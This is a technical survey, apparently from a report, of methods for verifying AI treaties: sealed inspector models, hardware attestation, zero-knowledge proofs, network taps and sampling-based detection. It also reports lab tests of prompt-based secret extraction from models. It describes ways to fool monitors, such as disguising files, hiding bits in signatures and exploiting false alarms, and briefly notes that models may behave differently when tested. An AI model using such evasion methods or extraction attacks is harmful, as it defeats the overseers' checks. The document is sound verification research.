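Shumailov and colleagues call their proposal a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree beforehand on the model, the prompt, and what may go in and come out. For A and B, the prompt would contain the wording of the ban, and only the three agreed verdicts could come out.

The environment has to guarantee that the model retains nothing between inspections and that information moves only along routes the parties have fixed in advance. The parties also have to be able to verify both. As an ideal case, Shumailov and colleagues imagine a chip with an open model built into its circuits. The parties X-ray the chip to check it against its blueprints, enclose it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and switch off the power to clear its memory. The researchers acknowledge that current technology provides these guarantees only in part. The model also has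 to be capable and trustworthy, which no environment can guarantee.

In their example, a regulator checks how a business stores passwords. The model can't change the files it reads, and a filter blocks every output except YES and NO. If something in the files confuses the model, it may give the wrong answer, but the filter still keeps it from printing a customer's password.

Secure multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs don't need a shared machine. They rely on mathematical assumptions, and some versions of multi-party computation also rely on the parties not colluding. They need more computation as the circuit grows, whereas the sealed environment needs as much as it takes to run the model. For a small, well-defined calculation, cryptography may therefore need less computation as well as being safer. Shumailov and colleagues suggest combining the two by having the model write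 the circuit for any part of the task that cryptography can handle.

### From a key in the chip to a checked verdict

Attestation lets A check from a distance what ran on B's premises. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, traces the process back to a secret key inside the processor. For A and B's inspector, it would work like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each processor and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
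2. When the machine starts, the processor hashes each layer of software before running it and combines the result with the hashes of the earlier layers. A change to any layer changes the final value.
3. The approved software loads the inspector and hashes its weights, the prompt and the output rule.
4. A sends a random number that it has never used before.
5. The inspector reads B's files and reaches a verdict. The machine signs the verdict together with the hashes and A's random number.
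6. A checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares the hashes with those of its own copies, and confirms that the random number is the one it sent.

Without the random number, B could save a favourable verdict from January and present it again in June. B can also check the software before releasing any files, then encrypt them so that only the attested program can decrypt them.

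The hashes have to cover everything that affects the answer. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised settings that the hashes might leave out when it audited WhatsApp's private AI system. If the inspector loaded its output rule from an unhashed file, B could change the rule without invalidating the signature.

The signature could also leak information. It consists of hundreds of random-looking bits, and a dishonest chip could hide some of B's secrets in them. To prevent this, B could insist on a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message.

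### Two working prototypes

Duddu and He built their system on a server with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, a chip for AI computation. Intel's TDX technology protects a whole virtual machine, and the H100 has its own confidential mode. The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The system signs each stage separately. One signature fixes the model's weights, and another fixes each party's input without revealing it. The signature on the answer then ties everything together:

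σ(answer) = Sign(Hash(prompt, σ(input), σ(model), output), random number)

Changing one weight or one character of the input would invalidate this signature, because it covers the earlier ones. Other signatures record whether the leak monitor flagged the answer and, if so, what text replaced it. When the system searches a database, it also signs the number of records it has read, so the machine's operator can't skip any that the database's owner committed to. But if B owns the database, B could still leave records out before making the commitment.

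Hardware signatures are slower than ordinary ones, so Duddu and He make one signature cover many results. With four results, the system hashes each one, combines the hashes in pairs, and then hashes the two pairs together. The processor signs only this final hash. To check its own result, a party needs two other hashes, one for the neighbouring result and one for the other pair. With 1,024 results, it would need ten. The system can also create a signing key inside the protected machine, have the hardware attest to it once, and use it for all later signatures.

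With these measures, attestation adds very little to the running time. Hashing and signing added 0.02% to 0.18% with hardware signatures, and at most 0.014% with the internal key. Hashing the weights took about a minute, but the system does this only once. Duddu and He also cite earlier benchmarks in which running a model in protected hardware added less than 7% overhead.

The privacy measures were much slower. A model took 2 to 3 seconds to answer a question, the leak monitor took another 8.6 seconds, and rewriting a flagged answer took 29.4 seconds. For a three-valued verdict, a few lines of ordinary code could replace both the monitor and the rewriter. But reading every record to hide the question would still take more than two days for a database of 100,000 records, at about 2 seconds a record.

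*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, in which a developer wants to keep its model secret and an auditor wants to keep its test questions secret. Each encrypts its material for a protected machine, which runs the test and publishes only a signed total score. When someone later uses the model, the machine confirms that the model's weights match those that were tested. This stops a developer from submitting a safe model for testing and then giving customers a different one. A and B could use the same method for the secret tests that A wants to run on B's models.

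The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no AI chips, so Schnabl and colleagues had to compress a small Llama model to make it fit. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary AI chip. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on the AI chip. The same number of ordinary processor cores without the enclave cost $2.61, so the lack of an AI chip multiplied the cost by about 22 and the enclave roughly doubled it again. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a protected AI chip could reduce the overhead to about five times the normal cost. The benchmarks that Duddu and He cite suggest a far lower overhead.

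### No chip that both sides trust

A valid signature proves only that someone with a certified key made it. Gloria Z points out that anyone who has the key, or can certify a new one, could in principle sign an attestation for software that never ran. Duddu and He therefore assume that all parties trust Intel and Nvidia, while Schnabl and colleagues assume that all parties trust Amazon.

These are all American companies. If China inspected an American data centre, it would depend on companies under American law to certify that the United States was complying. If the United States inspected a Chinese one, China would have to load its secrets into American chips. Using Chinese chips would reverse the problem. Researchers have also defeated commercial enclaves when they had physical access to them, and a state has physical access to every machine on its own territory.

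Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several makers, so that A and B can each rely on the attestation they trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off but increases the risk of a leak, because a single compromised chip is enough to expose B's files.

Experiments with Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, give a rough idea of how much relying on mathematics instead slows computation. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) timed the first three methods in the table on H100 chips. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports the time for zkLLM, a system for zero-knowledge proofs. Since the zkLLM figure comes from a different experiment, only the orders of magnitude are comparable.

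| Method | Time for one run | What the parties have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computation | 0.053 seconds | Whoever runs the machine |
| Protected hardware | 0.054 seconds | The chip maker |
| Secure multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | The mathematics, and each other to follow the protocol |
| Zero-knowledge proof (zkLLM) | 388 seconds | The mathematics |

The multi-party computation also exchanged about 39 gigabytes of data per test question. Duddu and He cite two even slower systems that need five to eight minutes per token. The computation also assumes that both parties follow the protocol, and rival states couldn't rely on that. Versions without this assumption exist, but they are generally less efficient.

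### Running the inspector twice

A and B could each bring their own computer instead of relying on a shared chip. Both computers would stand in a guarded room in B's facility, load the same inspector and read the same files. The verdict would leave the room only if both computers produced it, so B couldn't use its computer to send out a false "yes" and would notice if A's computer added anything to the verdict.

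The two sides would then only have to jointly inspect the parts that connect the computers. These can be very simple, such as a glass splitter that gives each side a copy of every signal, or a one-way link with a laser at one end and a light sensor at the other. Neither contains any software. The gateway that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed could remove messages hidden in the timing of the signals or in the light itself. Shielding would have to block radio signals, and guards from both sides would have to watch for tampering.

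This arrangement would resolve much of the dispute over who keeps the device. A built its own computer, so A doesn't need to take it home afterwards to look for hidden switches, and B can destroy it in case it has retained secrets. Duddu and He ran their main model and both helper models on a single H100, so a second computer for an inspector of that size would cost little compared with the guards and the shielding.

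The difficulty is that two computers can produce different outputs from the same model and input even if nobody has tampered with either. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different chips add in different orders, and a tiny difference can change which word a model picks next and therefore the rest of its output. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that outputs can diverge even when the model always chooses the most likely word.

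The verdicts might still agree when the reasoning behind them differs, but a borderline case could come out as "yes" on one computer and "no" on the other. The parties couldn't tell whether a rounding error or sabotage caused the disagreement. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme that accepts small numerical differences when it repeats a computation. A and B would probably prefer exact agreement, since a cheat could exploit any tolerance.

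Exact agreement between an original run and a checker's rerun now seems achievable for running models. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a checker can reproduce a model's output to the last bit on Nvidia systems without slowing the original run. The software must avoid one class of operations that add numbers in a random order, and the operator must record details such as the chip type and the number of requests processed together. Even ordinary processors can then repeat the calculation.

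The same method could check what B claims about the models it runs in its data centre. If an auditor repeats 3,000 randomly chosen computations and finds no discrepancy, it can be 95% confident that B has misreported fewer than 0.1% of all its computations, however many it ran. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* estimates that this kind of sampling needs only tens to hundreds of processors running continuously. But sampling reliably detects misreporting only when a large enough share of the work is misreported, so it could easily miss a single forbidden experiment.

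Training is harder to repeat. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a language model whose entire training run others can reproduce exactly, on Nvidia chips, Apple chips or ordinary processors. Its developers saved the model every 100 steps, so a checker can repeat any part of the run without starting from the beginning. But the main calculations run several times slower than with standard software, and a developer in a race would be reluctant to accept that slowdown for its largest runs.

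### Proofs without a trusted machine

With a zero-knowledge proof, B could run the inspector by itself. B would commit to its files, run the agreed model on its own chips, and send A the verdict with a proof that this model produced it from those files. A would learn nothing else and wouldn't need a computer or guards in B's building.

Proofs have become much faster to produce. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by the time they need per model parameter per token. zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second and Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75, though part of the gain comes from a newer chip and Sable doesn't yet hide any information. FlashProve does hide information and takes 0.56 trillionths of a second.

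Proving that an inspector with 32 billion parameters had read a million tokens of code would take about five hours on one H100 at FlashProve's rate, and 11 days at zkLLM's. But FlashProve achieved its rate on passages of only 1,024 tokens, and the work of relating tokens to one another grows faster than the length of the passage. An inspector that has to compare a planning memo with code in a distant file would need much longer passages, so the proof would take much more time.

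Other systems make different compromises. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each part of a layer separately, which keeps each proof below 4 kilobytes, but its experiments used very small models. *Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes checking only a random path through the model. B can commit to the whole computation in 6 milliseconds, and A can verify the path in 12. This gives a weaker guarantee, and the proof could reveal something about B's files because it includes intermediate values from the path. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is designed for commercial services that keep their weights secret, but A and B wouldn't need to keep their inspector's weights secret.

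Proofs can also cover training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes 131 seconds to prove the work on 512 tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model, plus the time to commit to the weights. Large training runs use trillions of tokens, so B could prove only a small sample.

### Hardware built for verification

Chip makers could also build verification into AI hardware, with chips that record what they compute or that would not run anything without approval. Gloria Z considers a chip with a single model fixed in its circuits, much like the one Shumailov and colleagues imagine. She doubts the industry would accept such a chip, because companies replace their models often. An inspector could stay the same for years, so this objection matters less for an inspection machine than for a data centre. But the chip would still need its own manufacturing process, and both sides would have to trust the factory.

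Most of this hardware is still at the research stage, so it has no price to compare with the other methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that even existing protected environments on AI chips need more research before regulators or treaty bodies could rely on them. It also says these environments don't yet support work spread over several chips, which both frontier training and a large inspector would require. Duddu and He write that developers can connect several protected chips to run larger models, but didn't test this.

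Attesting to everything in a data centre is harder than attesting to one inspector. A protected program can't detect what other programs are doing on the same machine, so every attestation could be genuine while B used the remaining capacity for something else. Gloria Z calculates that if 1% of a 10,000-chip data centre went unmonitored, that 1% could perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 100 days.

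She is nevertheless fairly optimistic, because companies already sell private AI services that need the same technology and so have a commercial reason to improve it. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish their security chip designs for anyone to examine, but a published design doesn't show what the factory made. The secret keys are an even harder problem. One possible solution is to derive each key from tiny physical variations in the chip, so that the manufacturer doesn't have to install it.

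### The right model can give the wrong answer

Even a perfect attestation would show only that a particular model processed certain files and produced a certain verdict. Its signature would be equally valid if the verdict were wrong. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the compressed Llama model answered 51.4% of a set of multiple-choice exam questions correctly.

The openness that makes attestation convincing could also help B cheat. If A and B both have the inspector's weights, B can test disguised versions of its files on its own copy until it finds one that the inspector approves. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge this danger with open models. Withholding the weights from B would make this harder, but B would then have to show its secrets to a model it could not examine. Attestation would also fail to detect a model that A had trained to favour its own side before both governments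 approved it, because the hashes would still match.

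## Design studies: what an inspector could check beyond computing power

Once A can confirm that the agreed inspector ran, the two governments still have to decide what it should check. The easiest things to check are how many chips B has and how many operations they perform, because ordinary programs can count both. But a limit on operations weakens as algorithms improve, because the same number of operations then produces a more capable model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. It uses the size of a training run only as a stand-in for risk, because Scher and Thiergart think AI safety is not yet understood well enough to discuss a more direct rule.

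Other rules govern developers' conduct, and an inspector could learn little about compliance with them by counting operations. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft published by MIRI, lists some that the United States and China might agree on. Developers would have to keep their models' reasoning in words that people can follow, rather than in internal numbers, and commit to every saved version of a model and the training data behind it. No model could be used, even inside the company, until it was on an approved list, and nobody could use approved models for purposes such as fraud or covert influence campaigns.

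### Declared and undeclared work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 working paper by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four co-authors, divides verification into two goals. A must check that B's declared work complies with the rules, and that B is not doing undeclared work. To check the declared work, A confirms that B's models and outputs came from the data and code B named, then tests whether these have the required properties. To rule out undeclared work, A accounts for all the computing time in B's known data centres and looks for chips elsewhere.

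An AI inspector would mainly help with testing the properties of declared work, so A would still need other checks to rule out undeclared work. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks:

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Log traces of what each chip ran | The chip supplier may be untrustworthy, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
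| Analogue sensors | Measure power use, for example, to see whether the declared work adds up to the total | The analysis probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Help and encourage staff to report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie convincingly |
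| National intelligence | Gather evidence through spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

The paper argues that each layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself, and that the layers are largely independent. The chance of catching a violation depends heavily on that independence. If each layer had a separate 50% chance of catching a violation, all six together would catch it 98% of the time. But if B did the work on chips without monitoring devices, the three technical layers would all fail at once, and the chance would fall to 88%. It would fall further if B also gave the work to a small, loyal team, because this would weaken the three remaining layers.

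Baker and colleagues drew on published research, their own analysis and interviews with 18 experts. Their paper has not yet been peer reviewed. They outlined a plausible solution to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that a cheater could get around the technical layers until much more research is done, whereas the layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation. The paper considers only AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

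In its survey, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks that, with serious effort, verifying rules on AI in data centres could be possible within a few years. It expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the mechanisms in their survey need years of research, though physical access to data centres could often make up for missing technology. In their view, an AI system that both sides trust to evaluate models could confirm complex properties without exposing secrets, but only if AI develops favourably.

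### From training data to automated research

Some rules can be checked without judgement. For example, Cankaya points out that checking whether a deployed model is on an approved list is unambiguous. But it takes judgement to decide whether to add a new model to the list, or whether a model's answers show that someone is using it for a forbidden purpose. Most properties that a treaty might cover involve both kinds of question.

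Suppose the treaty bans training on laboratory instructions for making viruses more dangerous. B would have to commit to its dataset and let a checker repeat some of the training steps to show that this data produced the model. A program could compare the hash of every document with a list of banned files, but B could defeat it by changing one character in each file. An AI inspector could instead look for any document that would give substantial practical help to someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. It would have to decide how to treat an advanced virology textbook, or a short story whose characters carry out the procedure correctly. It would also have to read every document, because if one in a million is forbidden, a random sample of 100,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one. Baker and colleagues list detecting data and code designed to fool such checks as an open research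 problem.

Evaluation results are easier to check if the rule sets a numerical limit. To check whether a model scored below 20% on a multiple-choice test of weapons knowledge, A needs the answers and an attestation that B tested the same model it deployed. A program can then mark the test, but a plan for a cyberattack needs a judge. A low score is also hard to interpret, because B may have tested the model without the software tools its users will have, or the model may behave differently when tested. B's commitments could cover these tools as well as the weights, and Cankaya lists this as a possible rule. Scher and Thiergart warn that even with perfect security, the science of evaluations may be too immature to establish many of the properties that matter.

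A test also can't show whether B leaves a model's safeguards on afterwards. For that, the inspector needs a random sample of real requests and answers. A program can rerun each request and confirm that the approved model and filter produced the answer. Deciding whether the answer helped someone do something forbidden takes judgement. A question about laboratory ventilation may be innocent or part of a larger plan, and the inspector can't tell which without seeing the same user's other requests. Cankaya considers the use of approved models for forbidden purposes the hardest violation to detect. He mentions a commercial precedent, Clio, which the AI developer Anthropic uses to study how customers use its Claude models. Staff see only high-level summaries, and Anthropic keeps Clio's output separate from automatic enforcement. Governments would have even more reason for such caution, since a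 mistaken accusation could end a treaty.

The rules for models used inside the company could be much the same, but the evidence is harder to interpret. A program can compare the models running on B's internal clusters with the approved list and check permission records to see whether an AI agent could change its own training code. But engineers have to run a new model to test it for approval. If they ask it to fix a thousand real software faults, they may be measuring its ability or may simply want the faults fixed. To tell which, the inspector could check whether the repaired code went into B's products. The treaty could also avoid the question by limiting how long and on how many chips B may run an unapproved model.

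Purpose is harder to judge in research code. To check compliance with the rule about readable reasoning, the inspector would need B's code, experiment settings, results and planning memos, and would have to decide whether any experiment tried to make a model reason in a form that people can't read. A program could search for known methods but would miss a new one, which the inspector might recognise. B's safety researchers could have good reason to build such a model to find out how dangerous it is, so the treaty would need a rule on whether that is allowed. Such an experiment might also need only a few dozen chips for a day, far below the scale that Baker and colleagues consider.

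How far AI runs B's research is probably the hardest property to define. Suppose the agreement requires a person to choose every large experiment. A program could use the logs of B's AI agents and the records of who proposed and approved each experiment to confirm that a person approved every one. But an employee who approves 300 proposals in an eight-hour day spends an average of at most 96 seconds on each. An AI inspector could read the exchanges and judge whether the employee understood the proposals or ever changed one. Even then, an employee might approve everything because they are inattentive or because the AI system's proposals are very good. A and B might prefer a cruder rule that a program can check, such as a maximum number of approvals per person per day, though it would also slow down harmless research.

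### Recording everything and checking a little

All of these checks require records that B can't alter afterwards. Cankaya proposes to get them by recording everything that enters or leaves a group of chips and examining a small random part of it later. He builds on the network taps that Cankaya and colleagues designed, which engineers could add to existing data centres. If the chips only serve users, a group can be as small as a few hundred. Monitoring a training run may require a boundary around the whole cluster, because the chips exchange so much data. For a single user request, the system would work as follows:

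1. The request reaches B's chips and the answer returns over the same optical fibre. A network tap receives a copy of all the traffic.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in blocks without interpreting it. Only the hashes leave the building, and both A and B store them.
3. B hashes its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the data and writes a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.
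4. At any later time, A chooses some hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link to a closed auditing environment inside B's facility.
5. B supplies the data behind those hashes. Computers trusted by A, by B and by a third party each check the data against the hashes and repeat the declared computation.
6. Inspector agents, which are AI systems that read the request and the answer, judge whether the work broke a rule.
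7. The computers compare their results and release a verdict only if they agree. If the sample is clean, the verdict may contain nothing but the hashes A chose. Otherwise it can identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

Because A keeps the hashes, it can inspect old records again with a better model. B might find a disguise that fools the present model by testing it on its own copy, but it can't test the disguise on a model that nobody has built yet. Repeated inspection therefore has an advantage over inspecting everything once, as long as B has to keep the data for years. It deters a violation that B wants to hide permanently, but not one that gives B a decisive advantage before anyone looks again.

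Repeating a computation quickly requires AI chips too complex for A to be sure that nobody has tampered with them. Cankaya proposes giving such a chip the input but hiding the answer that B claims is correct. A small, simple computer that A trusts then compares the chip's answer with B's. A compromised chip could still return a wrong answer, but it couldn't fake a match without knowing B's answer. The comparison works best if the chip reproduces B's answer exactly, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* suggests this is possible when models answer requests.

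Some parts are already in commercial use. Cankaya notes that the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse installed 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic. But nobody has built the whole system, which he wants to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The inspector agents are among its least developed parts. In one demonstration he cites, Hausenloy and Li had a version of Claude use measurements such as power use, memory and temperature to classify whether chips were training or running a model and how large the model was. That is much easier than judging the purpose of an experiment.

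In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people mostly agreed on the outline of a first working version of a verification system. B would declare its work, and A would check it with added devices and a closed verification cluster. But the participants were already interested in building such systems, and Cankaya describes the field as tiny and short of money and talent.

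### Limiting what can leave unexplained

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes checking for undeclared work through its results. If B's chips secretly do forbidden research, the results have to reach B's staff. All traffic passes through a device controlled by A, which commits to it in encrypted form. From time to time, A picks an output at random, and B has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it well. B could do this inside an enclosure that A controls, A could do it inside one that B controls, or B could supply a zero-knowledge proof.

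Better predictions leave less room for a hidden message. If the permitted computation gives a word fragment probability *q*, that fragment contains −log₂(*q*) unexplained bits. At a probability of 99%, this is 0.0145 bits. A cluster that sends a million such fragments per second could send out at most about 14,500 bits per second in hidden messages, and would need more than 17 years to send a one-terabyte model. At a probability of 50%, the limit would be a million bits per second, and sending the model would take about 93 days.

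The method should therefore work well against smuggling models, but much less well against smuggling research findings. A one-page summary of an experiment might take up 3,000 bytes, or 24,000 bits, which B could send out in under two seconds even at the lower rate. B could also send it by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold such channels below a few thousand bits per second than to eliminate them. For now the ICML proposal is a design, with an analysis of possible attacks and a plan for a prototype.

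### How many violations a sample would catch

Checking every piece of work would be expensive, so both designs rely on random samples. Cankaya calculates that if a fraction *p* of the work is flawed and A checks *n* random pieces, the probability of finding at least one flaw is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This assumes that checking a flawed piece always reveals the flaw, which is reasonable for hash comparisons but not for an AI inspector's judgement.

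Suppose A samples a fraction *s* of all workloads, meaning individual jobs such as answering one request, and the inspector recognises a fraction *r* of the violations it reads. If B runs *v* violating workloads, the probability of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *sr*)^*v*

If 1% of workloads are sampled and the inspector recognises half of the violations in the sample, each violating workload has a 0.5% chance of being caught. With 500 violating workloads, the probability of catching at least one is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%, so an inspector that misses half of the violations it reads could still deter a large project. But the probability falls to 39% with 100 violating workloads and 5% with ten. The method would therefore suit a ban on large-scale fraud with AI much better than a ban on a short, decisive experiment.

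The calculation also assumes that the inspector's misses are independent. If B uses the same disguise for all 500 workloads, the inspector may recognise either all of them or none. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the probability of catching B falls from 92% to just under 50%, and sampling more of the work would barely raise it.

Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need for a closed environment, and proving only a sample of requests makes the computation more manageable. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day with a 13-billion-parameter model. With 100 chips producing proofs, B could prove about 11,000 requests a day, or one in 1.6 million. If every proof succeeded, A could be 95% confident that B had misreported less than 0.028% of its requests. This is a strong guarantee for so little hardware, but 0.028% of the fleet's requests is still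 almost five million a day.

### False alarms as cover for cheating

Cankaya argues that a state trying to cheat secretly is easier to defend against than an open attacker, because a single detection exposes it. He cites the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who study cheaters that fear being caught. Such a cheater is deterred if the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If a state would lose 100 by being caught and gain 50 by cheating, a 92% chance of detection is more than enough to deter it.

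Critics of the draft object that this works only if a flag means B cheated, and an AI inspector will also flag innocent work. Suppose it screens a million workloads a day, of which ten are violations, and flags 90% of the violations and 0.1% of the rest. A then receives nine correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags are real. A will get used to dismissing the warnings, so B doesn't need to avoid the inspector. If there is only a 10% chance that A acts on a correct flag, B's expected cost in the example above falls from 92 to about 9, and B gains by cheating.

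Counting the flags wouldn't expose B quickly either. Even if the false alarms were independent, their daily number would typically vary by about 32, which is more than enough to hide nine extra flags. Over a year, the extra flags would total about 3,300 against a typical variation of 600, and A would notice them if it knew the normal rate precisely. But a 1% increase in the false alarm rate, perhaps because B's customers had started asking different questions, would add more flags than B's violations did.

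Cankaya writes that deterrence weakens if B can pass off anomalies as malfunctions, and that an agreement in which A treats every fault as a violation would soon collapse. He proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. A and B would also agree on a series of steps in which B discloses more and more until they can attribute a flag to error or malice. He leaves the content of these steps open because he considers it partly a political question.

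The testing should help with technical faults, such as a corrupted file, which tend to have recognisable causes. It helps less with errors of judgement, because B can cause more of them by making innocent work look suspicious. The critics add that the inspector's error rate limits what any later procedure can establish. Further disclosure could still settle some cases, but with 1,000 false flags a day it would expose many of B's legitimate secrets. A might welcome the false alarms because they would expose those secrets.

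A second inspector could reduce the number of cases that reach this stage. If it had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about eight of the nine real violations and one of the 1,000 false alarms, so 89% of the remaining flags would be real. But two language models trained on similar text are likely to flag the same innocent files. If the second inspector wrongly confirmed a tenth of the false alarms, about 7% of the remaining flags would be real.

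## Laboratory tests: models that keep secrets, judge and negotiate

The calculations above assume detection and false alarm rates. Experiments can measure some of these rates, but the tests described here used encyclopedia passages, invented personal profiles and a dispute over a basketball jersey rather than data centre records.

The colouring test that Shumailov and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash is now mainly of historical interest, and the results were even weaker than they look. Gemini's overall accuracy was 35%. It recognised 14% of the valid colourings, and 83% of the colourings it approved were valid. Together, these figures imply that about 73% of all the colourings were valid, so a checker that approved everything would have been right twice as often as Gemini. Gemini also approved about 8% of the invalid colourings, so its approval was very weak evidence that a colouring was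 valid.

The prompt may be partly to blame, since it gave the colours as 1 to 3 and then used 0 in its example. The scores are probably more out of date than the finding that Gemini did better at writing a checking program. A program of a few lines can check any colouring without error, so a newer model's score on the same test would matter little to A and B. They need to know how a model handles material that no short program can check.

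### What a sealed model gives away

Duddu and He tested their prototype on three tasks of this kind, using public collections as the test data. In the first, a model answers questions about a private document. This test used 250 documents and 1,250 questions. In the second, several parties each submit a private set of texts, and the model names only the categories that appear in every set. The texts were 250 short encyclopedia entries. In the third, the model answers questions from a private database, tested with 1,000 passages and 250 questions. The secrets were names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers that an automatic detector found in the texts.

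They asked three kinds of question. Ordinary questions concerned only the task. Automated methods produced the hostile questions by searching for wording that would make a model reveal a secret, and the attacker knew in advance which words were secret. Indirect questions were meant to get the model to hint at a secret or describe it.

The researchers tested two defences. The first was extra training, in which they disturbed the model's internal signals in the direction most likely to cause a leak and taught it to withhold the secret anyway. The second was a monitor, a separate model that checked each answer and rewrote it if it found a leak. The table shows the share of answers that revealed a secret, word for word or in paraphrase. Each range covers the three models tested, Ministral-8B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B.

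| Task | Questions | No defence | Training only | Training and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Ordinary | 0–2% | 6–12% | 0–2% |
| Document | Hostile | 59–100% | 12–21% | 1–3% |
| Document | Indirect | 49–66% | 19–34% | 2–5% |
| Shared categories | Ordinary | 6–21% | 9–11% | 2–4% |
| Shared categories | Hostile | 49–100% | 9–13% | 2–4% |
| Shared categories | Indirect | 15–64% | 10–14% | 3–4% |
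| Database | Ordinary | 0–9% | 2–14% | 0–1% |
| Database | Hostile | 80–100% | 4–23% | 0–3% |
| Database | Indirect | 67–100% | 13–89% | 1–5% |

Without defences, two of the three models leaked a secret in nearly every answer to a hostile question. Both defences together kept leaks to 5% or less, but training alone sometimes increased them, from 1% to 12% for Ministral on ordinary document questions and from 67% to 89% for Gemma on indirect database questions. Most of the remaining protection came from the monitor, which caught between 75% and 98% of leaks in a separate check. Even if each hostile question has only a 3% chance of causing a leak, independently of the others, someone who asks a hundred has a 95% chance of at least one leak.

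On average, the defences made the models only slightly less useful. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the score for correct answers changed by between −3.3 and +0.5 points out of 100. In the ninth, Gemma on shared categories, it fell from 78 to 64. Accuracy on unrelated exam questions fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. But results could vary a lot between runs. The standard deviation of Ministral's document score across five runs was 15 points with the defences and 2 without them.

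Duddu and He also measured what an observer could learn from the records the model opened. With an ordinary search, the observer could pick out a relevant record 63% of the time. When the model read the whole database for every question, this fell to 5%.

These leak rates are lower bounds, as Duddu and He acknowledge, because a secret that the detector missed could not be counted as a leak. The judge that counted paraphrased leaks was another copy of Qwen3-8B, the model used as the monitor, so it would probably miss the same paraphrases that the monitor missed. The researchers also removed every question whose correct answer contained a secret. An AI inspector can't avoid such questions, since its verdict depends on the secret material. A phone number is also easy to list in advance, but B's most valuable secret may be an idea for training models that an expert could recognise from a vague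 description.

The results also don't show how larger models would behave. Duddu and He chose models of 7 to 9 billion parameters so that everything would fit on one chip. They expect the method to scale because others have used the same training on models of up to 70 billion. A larger model might follow the rules better, but it could also find subtler ways to convey a secret. The attackers in these tests used published methods and a handful of strategies, while a state could study its own copy of the model for years and attack the hardware too.

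Most of this matters a great deal for written reports and for delegates that have to converse, but little for an inspector that can output only three words, because a filter blocks everything else.

### Keeping a secret in conversation

Larger models seem better at withholding what they are told to withhold. In *POLAR-Bench*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave a model a private document, a task and a privacy policy, then had a second model ask it for both facts that the task required and facts that the policy protected. Across 7,852 cases in ten fields, including medicine, recruitment and finance, the leading models withheld more than 99% of the protected facts, while the weakest small model disclosed over half.

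Model size alone didn't explain the difference. The Swiss model Apertus protected 66% of the facts in its 8-billion-parameter version and only 58% in its 70-billion-parameter version. Scores on a hard science exam were a better predictor of secrecy. Some models kept secrets partly by being unhelpful. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, withheld 98% of the protected facts but shared only 75% of the facts the task required.

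The most damaging strategy was a series of yes/no or multiple-choice questions that gradually narrowed down the answer. A could use the same method to find B's training budget, so a rule against naming the figure wouldn't protect it. Gradual questioning over several turns was also effective. Zheng and colleagues counted a leak only if the protected fact appeared in a recognisable form, so their 99% figure doesn't rule out hints.

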